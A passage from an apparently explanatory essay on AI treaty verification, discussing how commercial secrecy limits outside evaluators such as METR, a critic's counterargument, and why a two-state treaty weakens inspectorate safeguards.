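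The host's secrets are also worth far more to a rival. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is among the most open so far, yet it withholds details of model architecture, which anyone would need to rerun a training run. OpenAI limited METR to thirty raw quotations from its agents' reasoning. AI companies fear that evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors, and under an agreement between the United States and China, some inspectors might come from the rival country. The draft agreement acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

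Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, disagrees that secrecy is a real obstacle. She points out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also protect their intellectual property. She is right that commercial secrecy alone doesn't make inspection impossible. But an aviation regulator has legal authority and doesn't build aircraft, whereas each party to a treaty between two AI powers would be inspecting its main rival. Rivals would more easily accept chip counts, sealed power meters and limits on cabling, because these reveal little about how a model works.

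A treaty with two members would also weaken some of the protections described earlier. If an inspectorate excluded State A's records from the model used to assess State A, the only remaining state records would come from its rival. A vote among models grouped by state would have only two blocs. The inspectorate would have to rely almost entirely on the trusted set, which would be empty at the start of a new agreement.
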